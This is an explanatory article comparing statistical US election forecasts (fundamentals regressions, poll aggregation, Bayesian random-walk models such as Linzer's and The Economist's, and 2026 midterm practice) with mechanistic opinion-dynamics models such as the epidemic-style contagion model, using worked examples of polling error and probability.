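# Forecasting United States elections with opinion-dynamics and agent-based models, compared with statistical forecasts

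## What election forecasts predict, and what "static" and "dynamic" mean

An election forecast is an estimate of the result, published before the vote. Most forecasters in the United States use statistical methods. They start with opinion polls, past results and economic data, and use the record of earlier elections to judge how far such evidence tends to miss. A smaller group, many of them applied mathematicians and physicists, simulates the voters instead. Their models contain a rule for how people change their minds, in some cases adapted from equations for the spread of infectious disease, and they run that rule forward to Election Day. Calling the first approach static and the second dynamic is misleading, for reasons that depend on how American elections and polls work.

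### The Electoral College and swing states

Americans choose their president through electors. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, Washington, D.C. has three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. In 48 states and Washington, the candidate with the most votes gets all the electors, according to the federal government's guide *Electoral College*. Maine and Nebraska give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. In 2024, Donald Trump won one elector in Maine despite losing the state, and Kamala Harris won one in Nebraska the same way, according to 270toWin's *2024 Presidential Election*.

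Under winner-take-all, a candidate gains no electors from extra votes in a state they have already won. The candidate with more votes nationally can therefore lose, as happened in 2000, in 2016 and three times in the 1800s. Even when the same candidate wins both the popular vote and the Electoral College, the margins can differ greatly. In 2024, Trump beat Harris by about 1.5 points in the popular vote and by 312 electors to 226.

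Most states are safe for one party. A swing state is one that either party could plausibly win, and in 2024 there were seven: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they had 93 electoral votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2024 U.S. elections results*, and Trump won all seven. Without them, Harris led 226 to 219, with neither candidate at the 270 needed to win, so a forecaster could have called every other state correctly without knowing who would become president.

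Pollsters concentrate on swing states. In *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) counted 291 state-level presidential polls in the last two weeks of the campaign, 190 of them in the seven swing states. Any state-by-state model therefore has plenty of data where the race is close and very little elsewhere.

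### What a forecast can give

Forecasters publish several different quantities, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest is the national vote share. For a state, the usual quantity is the margin of victory, the difference in percentage points between the two leading candidates' shares. The margin error is the distance between the forecast margin and the real one, whichever party the forecast overestimated. For example, if a poll shows the Democrat ahead by 2 points and the Democrat wins by 6, the error is 4 points (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*).

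A forecaster may also name only the winner, which discards the size of the lead. In the 2026 midterms, the elections for Congress and many governorships held halfway through a presidential term, the final polling average in the Texas governor's race had the wrong candidate ahead. The average in Georgia's governor's race badly understated the margin, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, but it had the right candidate ahead, so it would count as a success if only winners were scored.

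Last, a forecast can give the probability of winning, or a coarser verbal rating such as "toss-up" or "likely." A single election can't show whether a 70% chance was right, so judging probabilities takes many races.

In 2016, Hillary Clinton won the popular vote, roughly as the national polls had indicated, but lost the presidency. By Pasek and colleagues' count, national polls in the final two weeks missed the popular-vote margin by an average of 2.1 points, which is good by historical standards. State polls missed by an average of 5.7 points.

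### Why polls miss

A poll records what a sample of people say, on a given day, about how they intend to vote. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other respects. An election counts the votes people actually cast. Errors can arise at several points between the poll and the election result.

The familiar kind of polling error is sampling error, which arises because chance decides who is sampled. If a share p of n randomly chosen people back a candidate, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 800 people in an even race, that is about 3.5 points on one candidate's share and twice as much on the margin between two candidates, since what one gains the other loses. The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, calculated that a pollster would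 need about 65,000 respondents per survey to have a 95% chance of detecting a one-point change in support. Media polls typically have between 1,000 and 1,500. This makes it hard to model how opinion moves, because the movements of interest are often too small to detect in a single poll.

Polls also have errors beyond sampling error. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 late-campaign polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, roughly double what the pollsters' stated margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls and only 73% of Senate polls. Polls of the same election shared about 2 points of error on average, which averaging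 more polls does not reduce. Jackman warns that if the polls lean the same way, pooling them only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

One source of shared error is nonresponse. More than 90% of the people pollsters approach do not take part, and if those who do differ politically from those who don't in ways that weighting fails to correct, all the polls can err in the same direction. Another source is the likely-voter screen, the rule a pollster uses to decide which respondents will turn out. Pollsters use similar rules, so unexpected turnout causes errors in many polls at once.

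The 2026 midterms help tell these two apart. Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998, according to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Morris, who runs polls and forecasts, blames the likely-voter screens. Among respondents in Morris's own surveys who said they would definitely vote, Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost exactly matching the electorate that turned out in 2026. That group favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, and the actual margin was on track to be about 14. So the sample included the right people, but the models that relied most on past voting history were the worst at identifying them. Morris concedes that this check would miss Trump voters who switched sides and also avoided surveys. But Keeter (2026), in *A First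 Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, notes that Democratic supporters were more willing than Republicans to take surveys, which on its own would have made the polls overstate Democratic support.

In 2024, the polls overstated Democrats by 2.7 points across all contests. Pasek and colleagues also trace a moderate share of that error to turnout, since most surveys assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, while turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that pollsters' efforts to correct for missing Trump voters may have contributed to the 2026 miss. Subtracting the 2024 error from the 2026 polls would have made them less accurate.

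Late deciders make up their minds after the last poll. In 2016, about 13% of voters nationally chose in the final week. GBH's *Pollsters find at best mixed evidence Comey letter swayed election* (2017) reported that they favored Trump 45% to 42% nationally and by much wider margins in Wisconsin, Florida, Michigan and Pennsylvania. AAPOR's review of the 2016 polls listed real change in voters' preferences in the final week or so among the best-supported explanations for the polls' errors.

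Late movement is the one source of error that a model of changing minds might be able to anticipate. Such a model can't correct a sample with too few Republicans, for example. In most elections, there seems to be little movement in the final weeks. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. Earlier polls were less accurate, so a model of changing minds could help more in July than in late October.

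### House effects and correlated error

Polling organisations also have house effects, which are consistent leans toward one party relative to other organisations. The causes are mostly mundane. Jackman lists the mode of interview, the weighting, the wording and order of questions, and the time of day a company interviews.

During the 2024 campaign, Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* estimated house effects, which are pollsters' consistent leans toward one candidate relative to other polls. Rasmussen Reports polls were 2.6 points worse for Harris than the average, Ipsos polls were 1.9 points better, and polls from the *New York Times* and Siena College showed almost no lean. Nate Silver's model therefore treated a one-point Trump lead from Rasmussen as about a two-point Harris lead. The model measures house effects against other polls, chiefly those from highly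 rated nonpartisan firms, so correcting for them makes pollsters' results more consistent with one another but doesn't remove an error they all share.

Polling errors are also shared across states. In 2026 Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races Morris examined, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Forecasters call this correlated error. Correlated misses add up across states, whereas independent ones would often offset each other. Eighteen days before the vote, Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, calculated that a typical national miss of 3.7 points, plus some noise in each state, could leave Democrats with 47 to 56 seats. They won 56, by Stevenson's count.

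### Two meanings of "static" and three of "dynamic"

Political scientists often use "static" for a single forecast issued well before the election. Its inputs are fundamentals, meaning predictors other than polls, such as economic growth, incumbency and past results. The forecaster uses past elections to estimate how these predictors relate to the vote, enters their current values and does not update the forecast afterwards. Later events can therefore make it outdated. In 2024, several forecasters had already finished models built around Joe Biden's candidacy when he withdrew on July 21.

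"Static" can also describe a way of averaging polls. Suppose one poll of 1,400 people puts a party at 53% and another of 2,500 people puts it at 50%. Jackman shows that weighting each poll by its precision gives an average of 51.1%. This calculation assumes that support did not change between the polls.

"Dynamic" is harder to define. In *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) call a forecast dynamic if analysts regularly update it. By that definition, the running average on the website RealClearPolling is dynamic, even if each day's figure is a static average of the kind just described.

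Statisticians often use "dynamic" in a stronger sense, to mean that support itself changes from day to day inside the model. In Jackman's model of the 2004 Australian campaign, today's support is yesterday's support plus a small random step, and the polls are noisy and possibly biased readings of it. Drew Linzer's model of presidential elections and *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast also let support drift over time, and both use Bayesian methods to combine polls with historical information.

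A mechanistic model uses an explicit rule for how voters change their minds, usually through contact with other voters, and calculates the movement of support from that rule. This means it can predict a direction of change. If Democrats are winning over undecided voters faster than Republicans are, it forecasts a growing Democratic lead even when no new poll comes in. A purely random step is as likely to go up as down, so a model that uses only random steps gives today's number as its best guess for next week. Predicting a direction could make a mechanistic model more accurate than a drifting average, but the model could also extend a trend that was only noise in the polls.

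Many of the best-known statistical forecasts are already dynamic. Forecasters update them constantly, and some of the models let support drift over time. The useful comparison is between statistical and mechanistic models, to find out whether an explicit rule for persuasion improves accuracy beyond what the polls already provide.

### The families of mechanistic model

Compartmental models divide the population into a few groups and use equations to describe how people move between them. The main example for American elections is the contagion model of Volkening, Linder, Porter and Rempala, later named cRUD. In this model, committed Republicans and Democrats "infect" undecided voters in their own state and in others.

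In voter models, each person occasionally copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. Some versions add stubborn voters, who influence others but never change their own minds.

In majority-rule models, people meet in small groups and everyone adopts the group's majority opinion. In the closely related threshold models, a person switches opinion once enough of their contacts hold the other view.

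Agent-based models for forecasting simulate individual voters and add up their choices. The simulated voters can have ages, incomes, party loyalties and sources of news, so these models can be far more detailed than the others, but they also need far more data.

Few of these models have a forecasting record. Branstetter and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, mathematicians who study political opinion have not worked on forecasting.

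### Live forecasts and back-tests

A live forecast is one published before the election. In a back-test, the modeller computes what the model would have predicted for a past election, using only data that were available before it.

Branstetter and colleagues posted live forecasts from the contagion model on their websites for 2020, 2022 and 2024. They also back-tested the model on elections from 2004 to 2022, each time removing every poll that ended after the supposed date of the forecast. Where they corrected for a pollster's past lean, they estimated the lean only from earlier elections. Back-tests are valuable because live forecasts accumulate slowly, at one presidential election every four years. But they are weaker evidence than live forecasts, because the people choosing the model's settings already know who won. Careful handling of dates keeps the result out of the data, but it is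 hard to be sure that knowing the result didn't influence those choices.

A fit that uses the election result is not a forecast, however closely its curve follows the campaign. Jackman's published estimates of house effects are not forecasts for this reason, because they use the actual Australian result to measure each pollster's bias. A version Jackman wrote before the election had to assume that the polls were right on average, and the result showed that this assumption was wrong.

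## How statistical forecasts turn polls into probabilities

A statistical forecast needs an estimate of each candidate's support and of how wrong that estimate might be. Some forecasters rely only on polls of the race, some use none, and most of the best-known forecasts combine polls with fundamentals.

### A regression on fundamentals

Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, forecasts presidential elections with a regression called the Time for Change model. It predicts the share of the two-party vote (the votes for Democrats and Republicans only) that will go to the party holding the White House:

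V = a + b₁A + b₂G + b₃T

Here A is the president's net approval rating in late June, the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. G is the annualised growth rate of real GDP in the second quarter. T is 1 if the president's party has held the White House for one term and 0 if longer. Abramowitz chooses the constant a and the three coefficients to fit past elections as closely as possible.

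In the 2016 version, published by the Center for Politics, each point of net approval added just over a tenth of a point of vote share, and each point of growth added just over half a point. Abramowitz (2024), in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election with Slight Edge*, put the single-term bonus at almost 8 points of margin, or about 4 points of vote share. Since the Second World War, the president's party had won 7 of 9 elections after one term in office, but only 2 of 10 after two or more.

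For 2024, the inputs were a net approval of −18, growth of 2.8% and a single Democratic term. If the 2016 coefficients are a rough guide, Joe Biden's unpopularity lowered Kamala Harris's predicted vote share by about 2 points, growth added about 1.5 and the single term added about 4. With a constant of just under 48, that gives the published forecast of about 51.3%, a lead of 2.6 points. Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points.

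All the inputs are available by early August, and Abramowitz doesn't revise the forecast afterwards. *The Time-for-Change Model and the 2004 Presidential Election* (Abramowitz, 2005) describes a forecast, made in late July 2004 before the Republican convention, that George W. Bush would receive 53.7% of the two-party vote. He received 51.2%.

The model's main weakness is its small sample. The 2024 version uses 18 elections, from 1948 to 2016. It gives the correct popular-vote winner in 16 of them, with an average error of 3.0 points on the margin, but Abramowitz estimated the coefficients from those same elections, so these figures don't measure how well the model forecasts. The forecaster also has to judge when an election is too unusual for the formula. Abramowitz left out 2020, when GDP fell at an annualised rate of more than 30% during the pandemic. The equation changes the predicted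 vote share by half a point for each point of growth, so it would have cut Trump's by more than 15 points for a collapse that few voters blamed on him.

### From a lead to a probability

Abramowitz noted that Harris's predicted lead was much smaller than the regression's standard error, which measures the typical size of its misses. A forecaster can turn those two numbers into a probability. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, the chance of winning is

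P(win) = Φ(lead ÷ standard error),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points and the standard error of that lead is 4 points. The lead is half a standard error, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the candidate has a 69% chance. In the other 31% of cases, the error runs against the candidate and is larger than the lead.

A 2-point lead gives a candidate an 84% chance of winning if the standard error is 2 points, but only 60% if it is 8. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the margin and publish very different probabilities. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, gives a similar example using the margin of error, which is about twice the standard error. A 3-point lead means an 88% chance of winning if the margin of error is 5 points, and 72% if it is 10.

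The shape of the curve also matters, mainly for large leads. Many forecasters replace the normal curve with a t-distribution, whose fatter tails make very large errors more likely. A candidate who leads by three standard errors wins 99.9% of the time under a normal curve, but about 97% of the time under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has particularly fat tails.

### Averaging the polls

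Sam Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton, used only state polls, the opposite of Abramowitz's approach. Wang's *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation* describes the method behind the Princeton Election Consortium, a website that began tracking presidential races in 2004.

For each state, Wang took the last three polls or the last week's polls, whichever was more, and found the median margin. The median is the middle value, so one unusual poll has little effect on it. Wang estimated the median's standard error from how widely the polls were scattered, divided the median by that error, and used a t-distribution to convert the result to a win probability.

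The next step is to combine 51 probabilities (one for each state and one for Washington, D.C.) into a distribution of electoral votes. There are about 2.3 quadrillion possible combinations of winners, but Wang used algebra to avoid listing them. Each state gets a factor (1 − p) + p·xᴱ, where p is the candidate's chance of winning it and E is its number of electoral votes. Multiplying the factors gives a polynomial, and the coefficient of each power of x is the probability of winning exactly that many electoral votes.

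Two imaginary states show how this works. The first has 10 electoral votes and a 70% win probability, and the second has 6 and a 50% probability:

(0.3 + 0.7x¹⁰)(0.5 + 0.5x⁶) = 0.15 + 0.15x⁶ + 0.35x¹⁰ + 0.35x¹⁶

The candidate has a 35% chance of winning all 16 votes and a 15% chance of winning none. The calculation is exact only if the result in one state gives no information about the error in another.

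On most days the calculation gave one candidate or the other a better than 99% chance of winning an election held that day. Wang found this uninformative and also published a "Meta-Margin," the uniform swing across all states that would produce an Electoral College tie. To forecast November, Wang let the Meta-Margin drift randomly in either direction, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in 2012, based on movement in earlier campaigns. The allowance for drift shrank in proportion to the square root of the days remaining. Barack Obama's forecast chance of winning was 90% in July and 99.2% on the eve of the election.

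Wang did not correct for house effects, arguing that an accurate forecast didn't need to because pollsters' leans had roughly cancelled out. Wang also distrusted adjustments because of a mistaken one in 2004. The unadjusted polls gave exactly the right electoral vote, but Wang had added 1.5 points to John Kerry's margin, expecting undecided voters to turn against the incumbent, and so predicted the wrong winner.

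The weak point is the standard error, because it is based on the scatter among polls, which doesn't reveal an error they all share. Wang tested for shared error by shifting every state's margin together by up to 2 points in either direction. In data from August 2008, this widened the range containing 68% of outcomes from 32 electoral votes to 44, and Wang concluded that shared error added only modest uncertainty. In 2016 he was so confident in Hillary Clinton that he ended up eating a bug on television, according to *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections* (Segger, 2026). State polls that year missed by much more than 2 points on average and understated Republicans almost everywhere.

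### Letting support drift toward a fundamentals forecast

Fundamentals are available early but miss whatever happens during the campaign. Polls reflect those events, but they predict the November result much less accurately in June than they do closer to the election. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer 2013) combines the two in one model. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a stated belief, called a prior, and revises it using the rules of probability as data arrive. Linzer's prior for each state comes from a fundamentals forecast, and the data are the state's polls.

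Linzer treats each poll as a random sample from the state's voters on that day. The underlying level of support has two parts, a long-run level for the state and a national effect that moves every state together:

logit(support in state i on day j) = βᵢⱼ + δⱼ

The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a change of scale that keeps support between 0 and 100%. On Election Day, J, Linzer centres each state's long-run level on its fundamentals forecast, hᵢ, and sets the national effect to zero:

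βᵢᴊ ~ Normal(logit(hᵢ), sᵢ²), δᴊ = 0

The rest of the campaign follows from a random walk that runs backwards. Each day's level equals the next day's level plus a small random step:

βᵢⱼ ~ Normal(βᵢ,ⱼ₊₁, σ²)

The national effect follows a similar walk. Running the walk backwards in time makes sense because fundamentals give forecasters a rough idea of where opinion will finish but very little idea of how it will get there. Linzer therefore fixes the walk loosely at election day and estimates its path from the polls.

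The national effect also helps the model estimate support in states with few polls, which is most of them. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, so the model estimated the early trend there largely from polls in the other 49 states. When support for Obama fell across the country after the Republican convention, the model lowered its estimate for Indiana as well.

Because of the anchor, the model can predict a direction of movement, which a plain random walk can't. If a candidate is polling below the fundamentals forecast, the projected line rises toward it. Two months before the 2008 election, Obama was polling below that forecast in most states, and the model projected a recovery. In Florida this moved the estimate closer to the result. The projection is based on the tendency of past elections to end near the fundamentals forecast, and doesn't model how voters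 change their minds. When the fundamentals forecast is wrong, it will move the estimate in the wrong direction.

To produce the forecast, a computer draws many random samples of the unknown quantities, each consistent with both the prior and the polls. Each sample contains a result for every state, so a candidate's chance of winning the presidency is the share of samples in which they win at least 270 electoral votes.

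Linzer tested the model on the 2008 election after the fact. With polls through Election Day, it picked the wrong winner only in Indiana. But its intervals were too narrow near the end of the campaign, and those that should have contained 90% of state results contained fewer than 80%. Linzer attributes this mainly to limitations of the polls, especially in states with few of them. The model has no terms for house effects or for an error that all polls share.

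### Why polls count for more as the election nears

The changing balance between polls and fundamentals follows from the random walk. Take a single state and suppose that fundamentals predict its margin with an error variance of F, the square of the standard error. The polling average measures today's margin with an error variance of P, and opinion moves each day by a random step with variance σ². With D days left, the polling average is a reading of the Election Day margin with a total error variance of P + Dσ², because the remaining steps add up. Weighting each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, gives

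weight on polls = F ÷ (F + P + Dσ²).

The weight on polls rises when D falls, when more polls reduce P, or when the forecaster has less confidence in the fundamentals and so sets a larger F.

Suppose, for illustration, that fundamentals put the Democrat ahead by 4 points with a standard error of 6, while the polls show a tie with a standard error of 3. Opinion moves by about half a point a day. If the polls stay tied for the whole campaign, the forecast changes like this:

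| Days left | Weight on polls | Forecast lead | Standard error | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 44% | 2.3 points | 4.5 points | 69% |
| 30 | 69% | 1.3 points | 3.4 points | 65% |
| 0 | 80% | 0.8 points | 2.7 points | 62% |

The Democrat's chances fall by 7 percentage points even though no poll has changed, because each passing day leaves less time for the race to move toward the fundamentals.

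In a full Bayesian model, these weights follow from assumptions about how much opinion can drift and how wrong polls can be, as Gelman (2024) points out in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*. Nobody sets them directly, so arguments about whether a forecast "overweights" fundamentals are usually about those assumptions.

Linzer's own prior was loose, with a standard deviation in a close state of roughly 8 points of vote share early in the campaign and 6 later. Linzer found that tighter priors produced misleadingly narrow ranges. In the back-test, polls taken four months before the election reduced the average state error by only 0.3 points, and most of the improvement came in the last six weeks.

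### *The Economist*'s model

An analyst posting as pakremp (2016) published a version of Linzer's model that included house effects and correlated polling errors. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) built a fuller version for *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast, described in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*. In *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, Morris (2020) explains that the forecaster first predicts the national vote from fundamentals, then breaks that prediction down into a prior for each state, and finally adds the polls.

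The version that *The Economist* used in 2024 has much the same structure, and Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, give its equations. For a state poll, leaving out some subscripts:

logit(p) = μ + u + α + σε

Here p is the support the poll would find with an unlimited sample, and μ is true support in that state on that day. The term u is an error common to all polls in the state. The term α covers known sources of bias, including the pollster's house effect, whether the poll was conducted by phone or online, and whether it sampled likely voters or all adults. The last term is noise particular to the poll, on top of sampling error. A national poll measures a weighted average of the states, so it adds information about all of them.

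True support again follows a random walk anchored on Election Day, but now the states move together:

μ(day t) ~ Normal(μ(day t + 1), Σ)

μ(Election Day) ~ Normal(f, C)

In these equations, μ is a list of support levels, one for each state, and f is the list of fundamentals forecasts. Σ and C are tables of how much each state varies and how closely each pair of states moves together.

A forecaster can estimate house effects from the polls but can learn almost nothing from them about u, the error they share. If one firm's results are always 3 points more Republican than everyone else's, the model can attribute the gap to the firm. But if every poll in Wisconsin is 3 points too Democratic, the results look the same as if the polls were accurate and Wisconsin were 3 points more Democratic. The forecaster therefore has to assume a plausible size for u, based on past elections.

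Heidemanns and colleagues address one cause of shared error, changes in how willing each party's supporters are to answer surveys. When one party's supporters become more willing, polls that don't adjust their samples for party affiliation shift, while polls that do adjust mostly stay the same. The model uses the gap between the two groups of polls to estimate the bias in the unadjusted ones, and allows that bias to change over the campaign.

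Other parts of the model depend on judgement. Heidemanns and colleagues based the correlations between states on past results and on characteristics such as education, set negative correlations to zero, and then added a constant to strengthen all the correlations. They chose the details so that the swings looked reasonable. When Han and colleagues varied the settings in a back-test, the forecast changed with the assumed confidence in the fundamentals, but much less with the assumed size of the daily steps.

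### Why correlated errors matter

Suppose a candidate must carry three states to win and has a 70% chance in each. The chance of carrying all three depends on how the forecast errors are correlated across states. If the errors are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of states, it is about 47%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the candidate wins either all three states or none, and the chance is 70%.

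The difference is even larger for an underdog. A candidate who needs to win all of three states, with a 30% chance in each, wins less than 3% of the time if errors are independent and 30% of the time if they move together. Assuming independence can therefore make a candidate who is slightly behind in several states look almost certain to lose. Correlation can also lower a favourite's chances. A candidate who needs only one of three states, with a 70% chance in each, wins 97% of the time if errors are independent and 70% of the time if they move together.

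Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024) estimated that ignoring correlations between states can bias a candidate's probability of winning the presidency by nearly 20 percentage points.

Forecasters have few elections from which to estimate the correlations between states, and mistakes can be hard to notice when the overall forecast looks sensible. In 2020 FiveThirtyEight, then Nate Silver's forecasting site, gave Trump a 58% chance of winning Alaska in simulations where he also won New Jersey, and a higher chance in simulations where he lost New Jersey. A Republican who can win New Jersey should win Alaska easily. Gelman attributes such results to the difficulty of modelling 50 connected outcomes at once.

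### What became of FiveThirtyEight

Most comparisons between mechanistic and statistical forecasts use FiveThirtyEight as the benchmark, but the site published Silver's presidential model in 2020 and a different one by G. Elliott Morris in 2024. Silver, who started the site in 2008, left in 2023 and kept the rights to his models, which now run at Silver Bulletin. Morris, who had worked on *The Economist*'s forecast, took over and built the new model. ABC News closed the site in March 2025, and Morris now publishes forecasts at FiftyPlusOne.

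The two models disagreed in July 2024, while Biden was still the Democratic candidate. FiveThirtyEight gave each party a 50% chance, and *The Economist* gave Republicans 75%. Silver complained that Morris's model gave the polls very little weight. Morris's and Silver's fundamentals forecasts were close, with Biden ahead by 3.3 points in Morris's and about 2.5 in Silver's. Their models differed more on drift. Morris estimated it from polls going back to 1948, which include campaigns with huge swings, such as 1988. Silver argued that voters are now too polarised to move that much. Morris's model had a larger σ² in the formula above, which reduced the weight on polls and widened the range of outcomes. FiveThirtyEight's range for Pennsylvania ran from roughly Biden +18 to Trump +17.

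Combining the sources could also produce strange results. In Wisconsin, FiveThirtyEight's forecast was better for Biden than either the fundamentals or the polls. The fundamentals had Biden winning nationally by 3.3 points but doing 3.2 points worse in Wisconsin, while the polls had him losing nationally by 1.5 points but doing only 0.9 points worse there. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that the model might have taken the national margin mostly from the fundamentals and Wisconsin's gap from that margin mostly from the polls, which would combine the more favorable figure for Biden from each. After Harris became the nominee, 538 (2024), as the site then called itself, changed the model to give polls more weight.

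### Forecasting practice in 2026

FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin published detailed accounts of their models for the 2026 midterms. A midterm forecast covers hundreds of races, many without polls, so these models rely more on fundamentals than presidential models do. Silver's presidential forecast relies almost entirely on polls by Election Day.

Both sites begin by adjusting the polls. FiftyPlusOne reduces a poll's weight by about 3% for each day of age early in the campaign and by 14% a day in the last two weeks. It shifts polls sponsored by campaigns or partisan groups about 2 points away from the sponsor's side and halves their weight. To correct for house effects, it subtracts a fraction n/(n + 5) of a firm's measured lean, where n is the number of polls the firm has published in that cycle. A firm with five polls gets half the correction and a firm with 50 gets more than 90%, because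 a lean measured from a few polls may be due to chance.

FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin also update old polls using the generic ballot, a national survey question about which party people plan to support for Congress. If Democrats have gained 2 points of support since a poll came out, FiftyPlusOne adds 2 points to the Democrat in that race and takes 2 from the Republican. Silver Bulletin makes only part of this adjustment because it found that doing so works better. Both forecasts convert polls of registered voters or all adults into estimates for likely voters. In early August 2026, this conversion raised the Democrats' national lead in Silver Bulletin's model from about 6.5 points to 8.

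For races with no polls, the sites estimate what a poll would show. FiftyPlusOne starts from the generic ballot and the district's past presidential vote, then adjusts for incumbency. Silver's system also accounts for whether candidates are beating expectations in districts with similar politics, demographics and geography.

The fundamentals in these models describe each race by the seat's partisan lean and the candidates' incumbency, fundraising and experience in office. FiftyPlusOne lets the effect of each predictor change between elections, since one that mattered ten years ago may matter less now. Silver blends a detailed version of the fundamentals with a simple one that uses only partisan lean and the generic ballot, and the simple version gets almost half the weight in many congressional races.

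Finally, both sites use ratings from outside experts such as the Cook Political Report, which place each race on a scale from safe Democratic to safe Republican. Experts can consider private polling and candidates' particular strengths, but they are slow to recognise a national swing. In early August, their ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about 2 points, while Silver's model estimated a lead of about 7. Silver shifts all the ratings to match the model's national estimate, then gives them about a sixth of the weight in congressional races with polls.

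FiftyPlusOne combines polls, fundamentals and ratings, weighting each according to its past accuracy and the uncertainty of its estimate for the race. By Election Day, a typical House forecast is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings. Four months earlier, fundamentals have the largest weight.

Both models also predict some movement in the race before the election. The president's party usually loses ground during a midterm campaign, so at the end of July FiftyPlusOne's polls-only component moved every seat 1.7 points toward the Democrats. Silver's default forecast made a smaller shift in the same direction, based mainly on Trump's low approval rating. *The Economist*'s 2026 model includes a similar pattern. According to Segger, the party out of power has gained an average of 1.3 points of vote share on the generic ballot over the last 190 days of midterm campaigns since 1994.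 These forecasts already account for the president's party losing support, so a mechanistic model of a midterm has to predict more than that to improve on them.

The last step is to simulate the election many times. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin each run 40,000 simulations, and *The Economist* runs 25,001. In each simulation, FiftyPlusOne draws a random national error and applies it to every race, then adds separate errors for each chamber of Congress, region, state, group of similar House districts and individual race. If the national draw makes the forecast 3 points too Democratic, every seat moves 3 points toward the Republicans before the other errors are added. A candidate's probability of winning is the share of simulations they win, and a party's chance of controlling the House is the share in which it wins at least 218 seats.

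To decide how large the errors should be, FiftyPlusOne back-tested its model on every election cycle since 2006 and recorded about 100,000 misses across races and weeks. Most of those misses are repeated observations of the same few national errors, so the site uses a fat-tailed t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of election cycles in the data, about ten.

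## The contagion model of party support

The statistical models described so far can let support drift, but they have no rule for what makes a voter change their mind. Volkening, Linder and colleagues took such a rule from epidemiology in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2020), treating intentions to vote Democratic and Republican as two infections spreading through the same population. Researchers had applied epidemic equations to politics before, for example in *An Epidemiological Approach to the Spread of Political Third Parties* (2009).

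### The disease model

The starting point is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. It divides a population into people who can catch a disease and people who have it. Recovery gives no immunity, so anyone who recovers can catch the disease again. If S and I are the susceptible and infected fractions of the population, then

dS/dt = γI − βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two fractions change. The term γI is the recovery rate. If γ is 0.1 per day, a tenth of infected people recover each day. The term βSI is the transmission rate. It multiplies S by I because a new infection needs a susceptible person and an infected one, and β combines how many contacts people have with how often a contact passes on the disease.

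Suppose β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1. When almost everyone is susceptible, an infected person infects 0.3 people a day for an average of ten days, or three people. This total, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number. As the disease spreads, susceptible people become scarcer and new infections slow down. The epidemic levels off when S falls to γ/β, here one third, because each infected person then infects just one other before recovering.

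### From infections to votes

In the contagion model, the susceptible group consists of undecided voters, independents and supporters of minor parties. Committed Democrats and Republicans are the two infected groups, and they recover by becoming undecided again.

Each state i has a Democratic fraction Dᵢ, a Republican fraction Rᵢ and an undecided fraction Uᵢ. In the notation of Branstetter and colleagues, the equations are

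dDᵢ/dt = −γᴰᵢDᵢ + Σⱼ βᴰᵢⱼ (Nⱼ/N) UᵢDⱼ

dRᵢ/dt = −γᴿᵢRᵢ + Σⱼ βᴿᵢⱼ (Nⱼ/N) UᵢRⱼ

Uᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ − Rᵢ

The first term in each equation is turnover. If γᴰᵢ is 0.006 per day, 0.6% of the state's Democrats become undecided each day. Each party has its own turnover rate in each state.

The second term is transmission, where Σⱼ adds up the contributions of all states, including state i itself. The transmission rate βᴰᵢⱼ measures how strongly Democrats in state j win over undecided voters in state i, and βᴿᵢⱼ does the same for Republicans. Undecided voters don't influence anyone in the model.

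The fraction Nⱼ/N is state j's share of the country's voting-age population. Volkening and colleagues derive it by counting contacts. For example, to estimate how many Democratic contacts an undecided Ohio voter has in Pennsylvania, they multiply the voter's average number of contacts by the chance that a contact lives in Pennsylvania, which is Pennsylvania's share of the population, and by the chance that a Pennsylvanian is a Democrat. The average number of contacts becomes part of β.

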